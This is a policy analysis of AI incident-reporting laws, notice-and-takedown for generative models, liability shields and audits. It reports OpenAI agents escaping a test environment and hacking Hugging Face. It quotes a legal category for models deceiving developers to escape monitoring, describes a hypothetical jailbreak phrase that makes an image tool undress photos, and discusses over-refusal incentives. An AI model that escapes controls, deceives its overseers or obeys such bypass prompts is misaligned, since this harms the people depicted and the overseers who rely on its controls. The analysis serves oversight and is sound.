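The state penalties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest such company, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU Act. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to influence a company with billions in sales unless the publicity also hurts it.

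New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. In September, California passed SB 813, which concerns independent evaluators of AI. It added a separate chapter to the Government Code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), so it did not change the reporting rules in SB 53.

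The EU's amendment took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. In practice, this also delays Article 73 reporting. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it also supervises systems integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. ChatGPT appears to qualify on both grounds.

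### What the reporting rules leave out

The two state laws have a very high threshold. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways.
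- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Neither state's law would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account, even if both had been in force in June 2025. Nobody had stolen or lost control of a model, and a school shooting is not one of the catastrophes the laws specify. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger would not have applied either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Both laws were designed to address failures of the most powerful models rather than the actions of one dangerous user.

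SB 53 also failed to cover an incident much closer to its purpose. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising, since losing control of a model counts under the law's definition only if someone is hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

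The EU's threshold is much lower. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), serious harm to one person's health can be enough under the Code of Practice, even if there is only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it. A company would still have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a crime or only talked with the person who committed it.

The Code also comes closest to requiring companies to look for incidents. Signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. These sources can reveal harm that would not appear in a provider's own logs. After first reporting an incident, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*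 (2025).

In California, the deadline for reporting a critical incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company that looks less may have less to report. New York's deadline can also start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred (New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026)), which makes it harder to delay a report by postponing an official conclusion. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying and responding to critical incidents, but this monitoring duty is limited because the company writes the plan.

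Reporting does not give a company a safe harbor either. New York's RAISE Act leaves the company's other legal duties in place, and although victims cannot sue under the act, they can still bring claims under other laws. The reports are exempt from public records requests in both states, which may make companies more candid.

More states may adopt similar rules. Illinois has already done so, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two federal AI safety bills, according to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

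From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymized incident totals, according to the reporting section reproduced on CounselStack. New York's summaries start a year later. If the first California summary includes few incidents, serious failures may be rare, or most of them may have fallen outside the definition, as the Hugging Face hack did.

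## Could notice-and-takedown work for a model behind an API?

People harmed by a model's output often know about it before the provider does, so their complaints could fill some gaps in the provider's monitoring. Copyright law already has a complaint procedure, but Congress designed it for taking down files.

A takedown notice to a video site gives the location of an existing file, which the host can compare with the copyrighted work and delete. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains that this is harder for a generative model because the notice concerns future outputs, which may differ from each other and resemble the original in different ways.

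Suppose an image service produces a near copy of a photographer's picture of a lighthouse. Deleting that copy achieves little if the next customer who asks for a lighthouse gets the same scene with the boat moved. To honor the photographer's notice, the service has to compare every later picture with the photograph and decide which are too similar. Google faced this problem in the Munich case, where a similar AI Overview appeared eight days after the publisher complained.

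A single notice to a model provider therefore creates a small monitoring duty with no end date. If the provider counts as an intermediary in the EU, the duty also has to comply with Article 8 of the DSA. A duty to filter one photograph probably would comply, because the recitals allow monitoring in a specific case, but a duty to filter a film studio's whole catalog looks more like general monitoring.

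Lee and colleagues think the DMCA's safe harbor almost certainly does not cover most generative services. They still expect that courts may end up with something similar, because two decades of rulings have shaped what judges regard as responsible conduct. Providers would accept notices, block infringing outputs they know about and cut off repeat infringers. Courts could reach this result by holding providers indirectly liable for their users' infringement, but *Cox* has since made that less likely, because ignoring notices is no longer enough for contributory liability.

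### What could a notice identify?

| Subject of the notice | What the provider could do | Cost | Likely error | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Delete the stored copy and any public link to it | Low | The model soon makes a similar one | Open the link |
| A person's likeness | Block the name, or match faces in uploads and outputs | Moderate, plus a database of faces | The filter blocks lookalikes and misses nicknames | Many test requests |
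| A copyrighted work | Filter outputs, or retrain the model without the work | Moderate for a filter, very high for retraining | The filter blocks parodies and misses loose copies | Many test requests |
| An abusive account | Warn, restrict or suspend the customer | Low | The wrong customer loses access, or the right one returns | Inspect the provider's records |
| A dangerous capability | Block certain requests, retrain the model or withdraw it | High | The provider refuses legitimate researchers | Repeat the reported test |

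Filtering is the most likely response to most of these notices. Henderson and colleagues expected in 2023 that a takedown for a generative model would in practice mean filtering its outputs.

A filter that looks for exact matches is easy to get around. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an option that compares passages of about 150 characters with public code. Lee and colleagues point out that a match of 149 characters would not trigger it. A looser filter catches more copies but also blocks more innocent work, because it can mistake other cartoon beagles for Snoopy. Social networks already use software that recognizes slightly altered copies of known images. AI companies could apply it to their models' outputs, but it would miss many pictures that copy a work more loosely.

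A person's likeness is even harder to define for a filter. American courts have sided with a racing driver who sued over a commercial that showed his car, and with the singer Bette Midler, who sued over one that used a soundalike. A filter that blocked names and faces would have missed both. Legal protection is also uneven, because these rights come from the states and mainly cover commercial uses. The DMCA does not apply to them, and courts disagree about whether Section 230 does.

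Removing something from the model itself is much harder than filtering. According to the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), training spreads the influence of each example throughout the model. To remove one photograph, engineers must either find and cancel its influence everywhere or retrain the model without it. The report judged the first approach, called machine unlearning, mostly impractical for deployed systems at the time. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) therefore uses "takedown" for the more modest goal of stopping a trained model from producing text too similar to a particular work.

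Suppose retraining costs $20 million and a provider receives 1,000 valid notices a year. Retraining after every notice would cost $20 billion. Retraining once a year would cost $20,000 per notice, but some people would wait almost a year and need a filter in the meantime. Deleting a work from the training dataset is cheap, but it only helps with future models.

US copyright law also lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them, which might include a model. Lee and colleagues call destroying a model exceptionally harsh, since it would waste all the computing that went into training. It would also take the model away from every lawful user.

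Checking whether a provider has complied is harder than checking a website. One visit shows whether a host has deleted a page, but a filter may work most of the time and still fail occasionally:

*chance of seeing no failure = (1 − failure rate)^number of tries*

If a filter lets through one forbidden request in 200, someone who tries 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no failure. They would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The provider might well ban anyone who asked for a forbidden picture 600 times, so outside testers would need its permission or legal protection.

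### A woman reports nude pictures of herself

Suppose a coworker shows Elena a fake nude picture of her with an image service's logo in the corner. The service runs on its provider's servers, and customers upload a photo and describe the changes they want. Elena does not know who made the picture.

Elena's notice cannot name an account or a prompt, because only the provider can see those. She can send the picture and state that it shows her and that she did not consent. If the provider keeps its outputs, or digital fingerprints of them, it can find the account that made the picture. If it keeps neither, it can trace the picture only through a hidden mark in the image. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) opposes most regulation of chatbots but supports making AI-generated images and audio technically detectable. To help Elena, the mark would also have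 to identify the account.

The Take It Down Act would help her more with a website that displayed the picture than with the image service. A private image tool may not count as a forum for users' content, and even if it did, the 48-hour removal rule would not stop the same customer from making another picture of her.

The provider must then decide how much proof to demand. X granted copyright reports from people who did not exist, so a provider that checks nothing can expect some false notices. But wrongly blocking a picture does less damage here than in most copyright disputes, because few people have a lawful reason to make a nude picture of someone who objects. An exception is an adult performer who edits her own photos and whose former partner reports them out of spite. The provider could block the picture immediately and check the complainant's identity if the customer objects.

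Next, the provider can delete its copy, suspend the account and look through the account's history. Uploaded photos of thirty different women would be much stronger evidence of abuse than one disputed picture. The provider cannot delete copies the customer has already sent to other people.

Preventing new pictures of Elena is the hardest part. Blocking her name fails if the customer uploads a photo without typing it. Matching faces would catch the upload, but the provider would have to store a map of her face and compare it with everyone else's photos. With 10,000 people on the list and a false match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, almost 10% of uploads would wrongly match somebody. Most of those errors would be harmless if the block applied only to nude pictures, but the provider would still scan millions of people's faces.

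A simpler rule is to refuse to make nude pictures from any photo of a real person. This needs no database of faces, and it protects people who would never have found out about the pictures. It also prevents some consenting adults and artists from using the service as they wish, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff. Elena's notice would then be most useful as evidence that the rule had failed, and the provider should investigate why.

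Suppose the suspended customer appeals, saying the picture shows his girlfriend and she agreed to it. The DMCA's counter-notice would be a bad model for this appeal, because he would get the picture back unless Elena sued him. Instead, the picture could stay blocked while a reviewer who had no part in the first decision examined the uploaded photo and his instructions, which are better evidence than a video host usually has. The reviewer could ask the girlfriend to confirm her consent and keep both sides' addresses private unless a court ordered otherwise.

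If Elena tested the block, she might generate more nude pictures of herself. An auditor could instead test it with fictional women, as researchers did on X. If the picture showed a child, even attaching it to a report could be illegal. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material.

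### Closing the accounts of repeat offenders

A copyright owner can tell a video site which account posted a film, but people harmed by a model's output usually cannot identify the account that generated it. The provider would have to count offenses from its own records. It should not count every refusal, since a crime novelist might trigger five in an afternoon. Confirmed violations would be fairer to count, but confirming them takes staff time.

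Apps built on the API complicate notice-and-takedown further. If five people misuse an app with 20,000 users, closing the app's account cuts off everyone else too. The app could instead send the provider a code in place of each user's name, so that the provider could block only those five.

Account closure will probably work best against customers who depend on their accounts, such as a business that has built its product on the model. It will be less effective against someone who can open a free account under another name. OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. Providers also need a reason to close paying accounts, and after *Cox* the fear of copyright damages may not be enough.

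### Appeals against refusals and bans

Over-blocking is the failure that the platform studies predict most clearly, and it would be harder to see in a model than on a website. When a host deletes a post, its author may notice and readers can ask where it went. A request refused by a filter leaves no output to examine, and only the user sees the refusal, perhaps without knowing that someone's notice caused it.

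A model provider also has a stronger incentive to refuse an answer than a host has to remove a post. In the earlier example, a post was worth $5 to the host, and wrongly keeping it cost $10,000. If a single answer is worth one cent to a model provider and the possible loss is the same, refusing is cheaper whenever the chance of liability exceeds one in a million.

Zhang warns that strict content rules would produce a "SorryGPT" that apologizes instead of answering. Competition limits this, because customers annoyed by refusals can switch to another model. But a filter that mostly affects a small group, such as nurses who ask about sexual injuries, might drive away too few customers for competition to limit it.

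Individual appeals will not solve the problem. Most people who get a refusal will rephrase the question or give up, and nobody would pay a deposit to contest losing a one-cent answer. Only a minority of Penney's respondents said they would challenge the wrongful removal of a post, which people generally value more than a model's answer.

A better check is to run the same set of lawful requests before and after the provider adds a rule. If the model refuses 100 of 10,000 requests before the change and 300 afterward, the rule probably blocks about 2% of similar lawful requests. An outside body should choose the requests and keep some of them secret, or the provider could adjust its filter to pass the test.

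Bans differ from refusals because an account can be worth a great deal to its owner. A company whose product depends on the model could lose its customers during the two weeks that a DMCA counter-notice takes. Before banning such a company, the provider should normally explain what it found and allow a reply, unless waiting would put someone in danger. After the ban, the company could appeal to an independent body, with the provider paying the fee if the appeal succeeds. Fiala and Husovec's experiment supports this arrangement, which suits bans better than refusals because a banned customer has a strong reason to appeal.

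If the provider tells a fraudster exactly which pattern it detected, he will avoid that pattern next time. The provider could instead give the customer the general reason and the appeal body the full evidence.

### Trusted flaggers, deadlines and a public archive

Trusted flaggers could be more useful for models than they have been for social networks. Reporting an illegal post removes only that post, but reporting a kind of prompt that defeats a safeguard could prevent thousands of harmful outputs. Fraud investigators and abuse helplines already see the results of misuse that a provider misses. But Sekwenz and colleagues found that the DSA's flaggers received extra work and no money for it. Testing a model properly takes more time than reporting a post, so the same arrangement would probably fail sooner.

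A single deadline would not suit every notice. A provider can suspend an account or block a phrase within 48 hours but cannot retrain a large model in that time. If the law demanded a complete fix in two days, providers would use the crudest filter available. Two deadlines would be more sensible, a short one for containing the problem and a longer one for replacing the temporary filter with something more precise. Fining providers for a badly run complaints system rather than for individual mistakes, as Germany chose to do with platforms, would also reduce the pressure to block everything doubtful.

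Public archives may be the hardest part to copy. Researchers could measure the accuracy of copyright notices only because Lumen published so many. A public notice from Elena would link her name to nude pictures, and a notice about a dangerous capability could teach readers how to use it. An archive for models would need to remove names, delay some entries and give vetted researchers access to the rest.

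Notices alone would also reveal little about over-blocking. Each entry should record what rule the provider added, how many requests the rule has stopped, and how many in a checked sample of those requests were lawful. The errors in the DSA's database suggest that auditors would have to compare these entries with the provider's logs.

### Should the DSA's notice rules cover AI models?

The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer proposed in 2023 that the EU extend the core of the DSA's content rules to large generative models. Providers would have to run a notice-and-action system, responding to anyone's reports of illegal content and giving priority to reports from trusted flaggers. They proposed this because the DSA covers intermediaries, and a model that writes its own answers does not clearly qualify as one.

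Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo defend a similar idea in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). They find it paradoxical that the DSA's tools apply to X when it builds the chatbot Grok into its network but may not apply to a standalone chatbot. They propose that providers accept the DSA's duties in exchange for a host's protection from liability. This would spare providers strict liability for what a "black box" generates, and Bassini and Palumbo think it would particularly help small and medium-sized companies. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT a search engine, which narrows the gap for one large service but not for smaller ones.

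If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for an accountant, a provider with a host's protection would owe her nothing for the damage done before she complained. The Munich court's approach of treating such statements as Google's own gives a company more reason to prevent the first false claim. Legislators could limit the protection to cases where the user supplied the harmful content.

Zhang argues against a compulsory system because copyright's procedure depends on conditions that chatbots do not meet. Infringing copies circulate in public, while a chatbot usually answers one person in private. A copyright notice points to fairly objective evidence, but people disagree about what makes an answer misleading or offensive, so providers would receive a flood of vague complaints. A host can remove a file with little effort, while AI researchers would have to spend a lot of time adjusting datasets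 and models.

These objections are strong when the complaint is that an answer is biased or unhelpful, but much weaker in Elena's case. The customer shared her picture outside the private conversation, its content is not a matter of taste, and the provider can suspend the account without changing the model. Zhang also accepts that governments might ban deepfakes.

False accusations fall in between. Zhang mentions Eugene Volokh's proposal for "notice-and-blocking", under which a provider would block a false claim about someone after being notified of it. The accountant can show that no court convicted her, so the notice can be clear. But if the provider simply blocks her name, users can no longer ask about her work, or about anyone else with the same name.

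Zhang argues more broadly that competition already pushes companies to improve their answers, and that most of them collect feedback voluntarily. This works when the person harmed is also the customer. Elena never used the image service, so she cannot punish it by switching to a competitor, and some of its customers may have chosen it because it makes such pictures. A compulsory notice system would meet most of Zhang's objections if it were limited to clearly defined harms to people who don't use the service, but not if it required companies to respond to every complaint about an answer.

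### Reporting a flaw instead of an output

A notice can also describe the weakness that produced an output. If Elena's coworker discovers that adding "for a medical textbook" makes the service undress any photo, the useful thing to report is that phrase. The provider can test it immediately, and one fix protects everyone whose photo a customer might upload.

Software companies have long accepted such reports about security holes, often for a reward. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Policies put model extraction, in which someone copies a model by questioning it, in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and 45% for harmful output. Yet most of the public incidents they examined concerned harmful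 content.

OpenAI has since widened its channels with a Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Its older security program had paid for 409 reports since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new program excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude, but it may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

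OpenAI runs a separate biology program for dangerous capabilities and has doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants have to apply and be selected, which keeps dangerous methods within a small group. An outsider who finds one by accident needs another way to report it.

The same trick often works on several companies' models, and a company that receives a report does not normally pass it on. Longpre and colleagues address this with FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. It follows work from 2025 that criticized the existing channels as cumbersome and incompatible. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and found that people who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted detail. Existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. FLARE-AI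 requires 6 and adds questions depending on the answers.

Only 3 of the 12 systems surveyed accepted anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to an employee who discovers misuse at work, or to a user who broke the provider's rules to find a flaw. It also makes false or careless reports harder to deter, although a provider can test a reported prompt without trusting the person who sent it. Copyright notices are harder to verify because the host often cannot tell who owns a work.

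Each additional recipient of a report could leak the flaw before it is repaired, and a company with no similar model gains nothing from seeing the report. A sensible default would be to alert the affected developers first and the public databases after a repair. FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose whether to share a report.

A shared reporting form does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw. A legal duty to respond would help, but if it covered only flaws that had been reported to the provider, companies would have a reason to make reporting difficult. The DMCA avoids this by requiring hosts to register an agent for complaints before they can claim the safe harbor. The same condition would give AI companies without a reporting channel a reason to open one, if they faced enough liability to want the safe harbor.

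## Could immunity or systemic-risk duties be tied to monitoring?

If a provider becomes liable only once it knows about misuse, it can limit its liability by not looking for it. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's customers use its model for fraud. The provider learns of 50 of them if it waits for complaints, and 600 if it spends $5 million on a search. Suppose also that it mishandles 5% of the cases it knows about, perhaps by leaving an account open too long, and that each mistake costs it $1 million in damages.

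- Waiting for complaints costs 50 × 5% × $1 million, or $2.5 million.
- Searching costs 600 × 5% × $1 million, plus $5 million for the search itself, or $35 million.

With these invented numbers, the provider saves $32.5 million by not searching for fraud, and 550 more fraudsters go unnoticed. The largest providers do search, partly to protect their reputations, but a smaller company with less reputation to protect might well prefer not to find out about the fraud.

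### Three ways to make looking worthwhile

Legislators could protect voluntary checks. Article 7 of the DSA partly does this by letting a host keep its liability exemption when it searches in good faith. But in the example, most of the cost comes from mistakes about what the search finds, which Article 7 does not cover. A more generous law could also excuse honest mistakes. Searching would then cost $5 million instead of $35 million, but a competitor that didn't search would still save the $5 million.

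A court could instead treat a provider as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. The provider that waited for complaints would then have ignored 550 fraudsters it should have known about and could owe up to $550 million, which gives it a strong reason to search. But courts would decide what a reasonable search involves only after something had gone wrong, when the warning signs look more obvious than they did at the time. A cautious provider would respond by closing every doubtful account, again resulting in over-removal.

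The remaining option is a separate duty to search, with a fine for an inadequate search whether or not anyone was hurt. If this duty were the only change, the expected fine would have to exceed $32.5 million to change the provider's decision. If the law also excused honest mistakes about what the search found, an expected fine above $5 million would be enough. A duty to search therefore works best with protection for companies that carry it out in good faith.

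### General monitoring and privacy

Article 8 of the DSA limits what governments can require of intermediaries, so it does not prevent voluntary checks. Whether it would allow a monitoring duty depends on what the provider must look for. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), the EU Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made a social network filter everything its users stored, indefinitely and at its own expense. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), it allowed an order to remove copies and close variants of one defamatory post, because software could find them without a new legal assessment each time.

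A duty to block known abuse images, or a particular prompt that defeats a safeguard, would probably pass that test, but a duty to read every conversation for signs of planned violence probably would not if the provider counts as an intermediary. A should-have-known rule could indirectly impose the same duty if courts assumed that a careful provider reads everything. Courts could avoid this by counting only warnings the provider already had, such as a complaint or a flag from its own software.

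The European Commission already treats the DSA's risk duties as requiring some active searching. In its preliminary findings on scam advertisements, it suggests that Meta verify its advertisers, exchange warning signs with banks and adopt "effective proactive and reactive measures" to detect scams. It also faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. But advertisements are an easier case than chats because the platform sells them and shows them to the public.

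People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, so searching those conversations is a greater intrusion than scanning public posts. Even voluntary checks need a legal basis in the EU, which in 2021 had to pass a temporary exemption from its communications privacy rules so that messaging services could keep scanning for child abuse images. A rule that held companies responsible for what they should have known would worsen the privacy problem, because they would want to keep old conversations to prove they had checked. If legislators instead imposed a duty to monitor, they could set limits in advance, such as having software make the first check and requiring providers to delete unflagged conversations after 30 days.

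### The *Russmedia* ruling

In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice imposed a duty to check content that did not depend on the platform knowing the content was unlawful. In *Russmedia*, an unknown person had used a Romanian classified-ads site to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and telephone number. The company running the site removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, which satisfied notice-and-takedown rules, but other websites had already copied it.

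The woman relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Court held that the site's operator shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement, partly because its terms allowed it to reuse advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Before publishing advertisements, the operator had to identify those containing sensitive data and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied. The hosting shield did not excuse the operator from these duties, and the Court said they did not amount to general monitoring.

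A site probably could not find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without checking all of them. The Court could distinguish this duty from an order to look for illegal content because it comes from privacy law, but the practical burden is similar.

After *Russmedia*, protection for voluntary checks is less useful to a company that must check anyway, and a should-have-known rule adds little where liability doesn't depend on knowledge. The ruling most strongly supports a narrow duty to check one kind of material at one moment, such as just before publication.

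It is unclear whether the ruling applies to AI models. The case concerned a marketplace that published advertisements to everyone, while a private image tool shows its output to one customer. But a tool that turns a photo into a nude picture does more with the person's data than a website that displays an advertisement. If the ruling applied to the image service in Elena's case, the service would have to check that she agreed before it made the picture.

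The same rule would be nearly unworkable for a text chatbot. A user who asks how to support a friend with cancer is sharing sensitive data about the friend, and nobody would want the chatbot to demand the friend's written consent before answering. Courts would have to limit the duty, perhaps to sexual images or to material the service makes public.

### Shields for AI developers

American proposals have mostly offered developers protection in return for disclosure, not monitoring. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would shield a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI tool and an error harms a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model, its known limits and the instructions that shape its behavior, and update them within 30 days of releasing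 a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

The duty to update after a failure starts when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that tests less would have less to disclose. The bill also has little to do with misuse. It would not apply to a fraudster, the customer who made Elena's picture or a teenager talking to a companion chatbot, because none of them is a professional serving a client.

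Some states have come closer to rewarding companies for looking for violations. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing or outside feedback. A violation found through an internal review also qualifies if the company substantially follows federal guidance on managing AI risks. The defense directly addresses the disincentive to look, but it protects companies from a fairly small risk because the act bans only a short list of harmful uses and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

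A 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots gives suppliers a defense against certain claims if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must cover matters such as regular testing and how the chatbot responds to users at risk of harm. This ties the defense to monitoring, but only for one type of product. An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone further, giving developers a defense against injury claims if a private, state-approved body had certified their models. A certifier that competes for developers' business might be reluctant to fail them.

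In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House instead recommended that Congress stop states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as Tran explains. This proposal is closer to Section 230 than to the DMCA because it does not make protection depend on anything the developer does. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

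Tran thinks a narrow design requirement would probably survive such a federal law. Her example is California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. A broad duty to keep monitoring, or to adapt safeguards as users change their behavior, would be easier to attack, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did. A state that wanted monitoring might have to make it a product requirement, such as a detection system that catches a given share of test cases, rather than penalize the developer each time a user gets past the safeguards.

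By October, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubted that existing law covers AI agents that cause harm on their own. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who will pay.

This fits awkwardly with the March framework. The two could coexist if victims could sue over what an agent does by itself but not over what a user tells it to do. But a user's vague instruction and an agent's bad decision may both contribute to the same harm. The developer would then have a reason to blame the user, and would also hold the logs that could settle the question.

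### Liability proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

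On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

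Trahan had earlier worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a draft with a different balance. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

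Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger measure in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

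Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting and doesn't identify a specific bill.

The RISE Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors released the CLAIM Act and the House proposal as drafts. The White House framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, which looks less likely under Democratic control. President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, so a liability law would probably need his agreement or a large bipartisan majority.

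A compromise between the two camps would be the most useful outcome for monitoring. The CLAIM Act would increase developers' liability, and a conditional shield would let them reduce it by monitoring well, so the two together would do more than either alone.

### What risk duties would mean for a chatbot and an API

Legislators wrote the DSA's systemic-risk duties for services that show content to the public. When those duties start applying to ChatGPT in January 2027, several will need to be adapted for private conversations. Applying them to an API would require further changes.

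| Duty | Chatbot run by the provider | API that other companies build on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The provider can study how its own users' conversations develop over weeks | The provider sees requests but often not the app, the person using it or the result |
| Independent audit | Auditors can hold test conversations and compare them with the provider's logs | Auditors also need test apps, and some customers' contracts leave no logs to check |
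| Researcher access | Researchers need test accounts or anonymized samples, because conversations are private | Researchers need permission to send requests that look like misuse, and customers' data is confidential |

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DSA's data-access rules will let vetted researchers request OpenAI's internal data and will entitle others, including nonprofit groups, to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

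Researchers' right to public data is much less useful on a chatbot than on a social network. A researcher studying scams can collect thousands of public posts on Facebook, but on ChatGPT can see only the answers to their own questions. Advertising is an exception, since OpenAI has announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe and will have to keep a public archive of them.

A model provider that offers an API would need help from the companies that build on it. The maker of a tutoring app knows that its users are children, but the model provider may not. A law could require large API customers to give the provider a short assessment of who uses their app and what could go wrong. The provider could then set stricter filters for a tutoring app than for a security company's testing tool.

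Audits could also reduce the disincentive to look, because an auditor can measure how well a provider searches without waiting for a real crime. Suppose an auditor creates 200 accounts that imitate known kinds of fraud and the provider detects 180 of them. Its detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A provider that had avoided looking would score badly even if its own records showed no fraud. The test may not cover methods that criminals have newly invented, so some of the test accounts should copy recent cases.

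Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (December 2026), *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September and requires them to form internal safety teams.

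Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until then, each auditor may have to work out with its client what to examine. The DSA's audits, which have legal force, have produced little evidence of major failures, so voluntary audits without common standards deserve some skepticism. They would be more useful if the standards included a detection test like the one above and the companies had to publish the results.

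### Which models should the duties cover?

A law must also specify which providers have to do all this. Existing rules use very different tests.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DSA systemic-risk duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | A model spread across many small apps, or a service in its first months |
| EU AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | A smaller model built into a widely used service |
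| UK Online Safety Act | What the service does, such as letting users share content or searching several websites | A one-to-one chatbot that does neither and cannot make pornography |
| EU ban on nudification tools | What the tool is for or can do | Every other kind of misuse |

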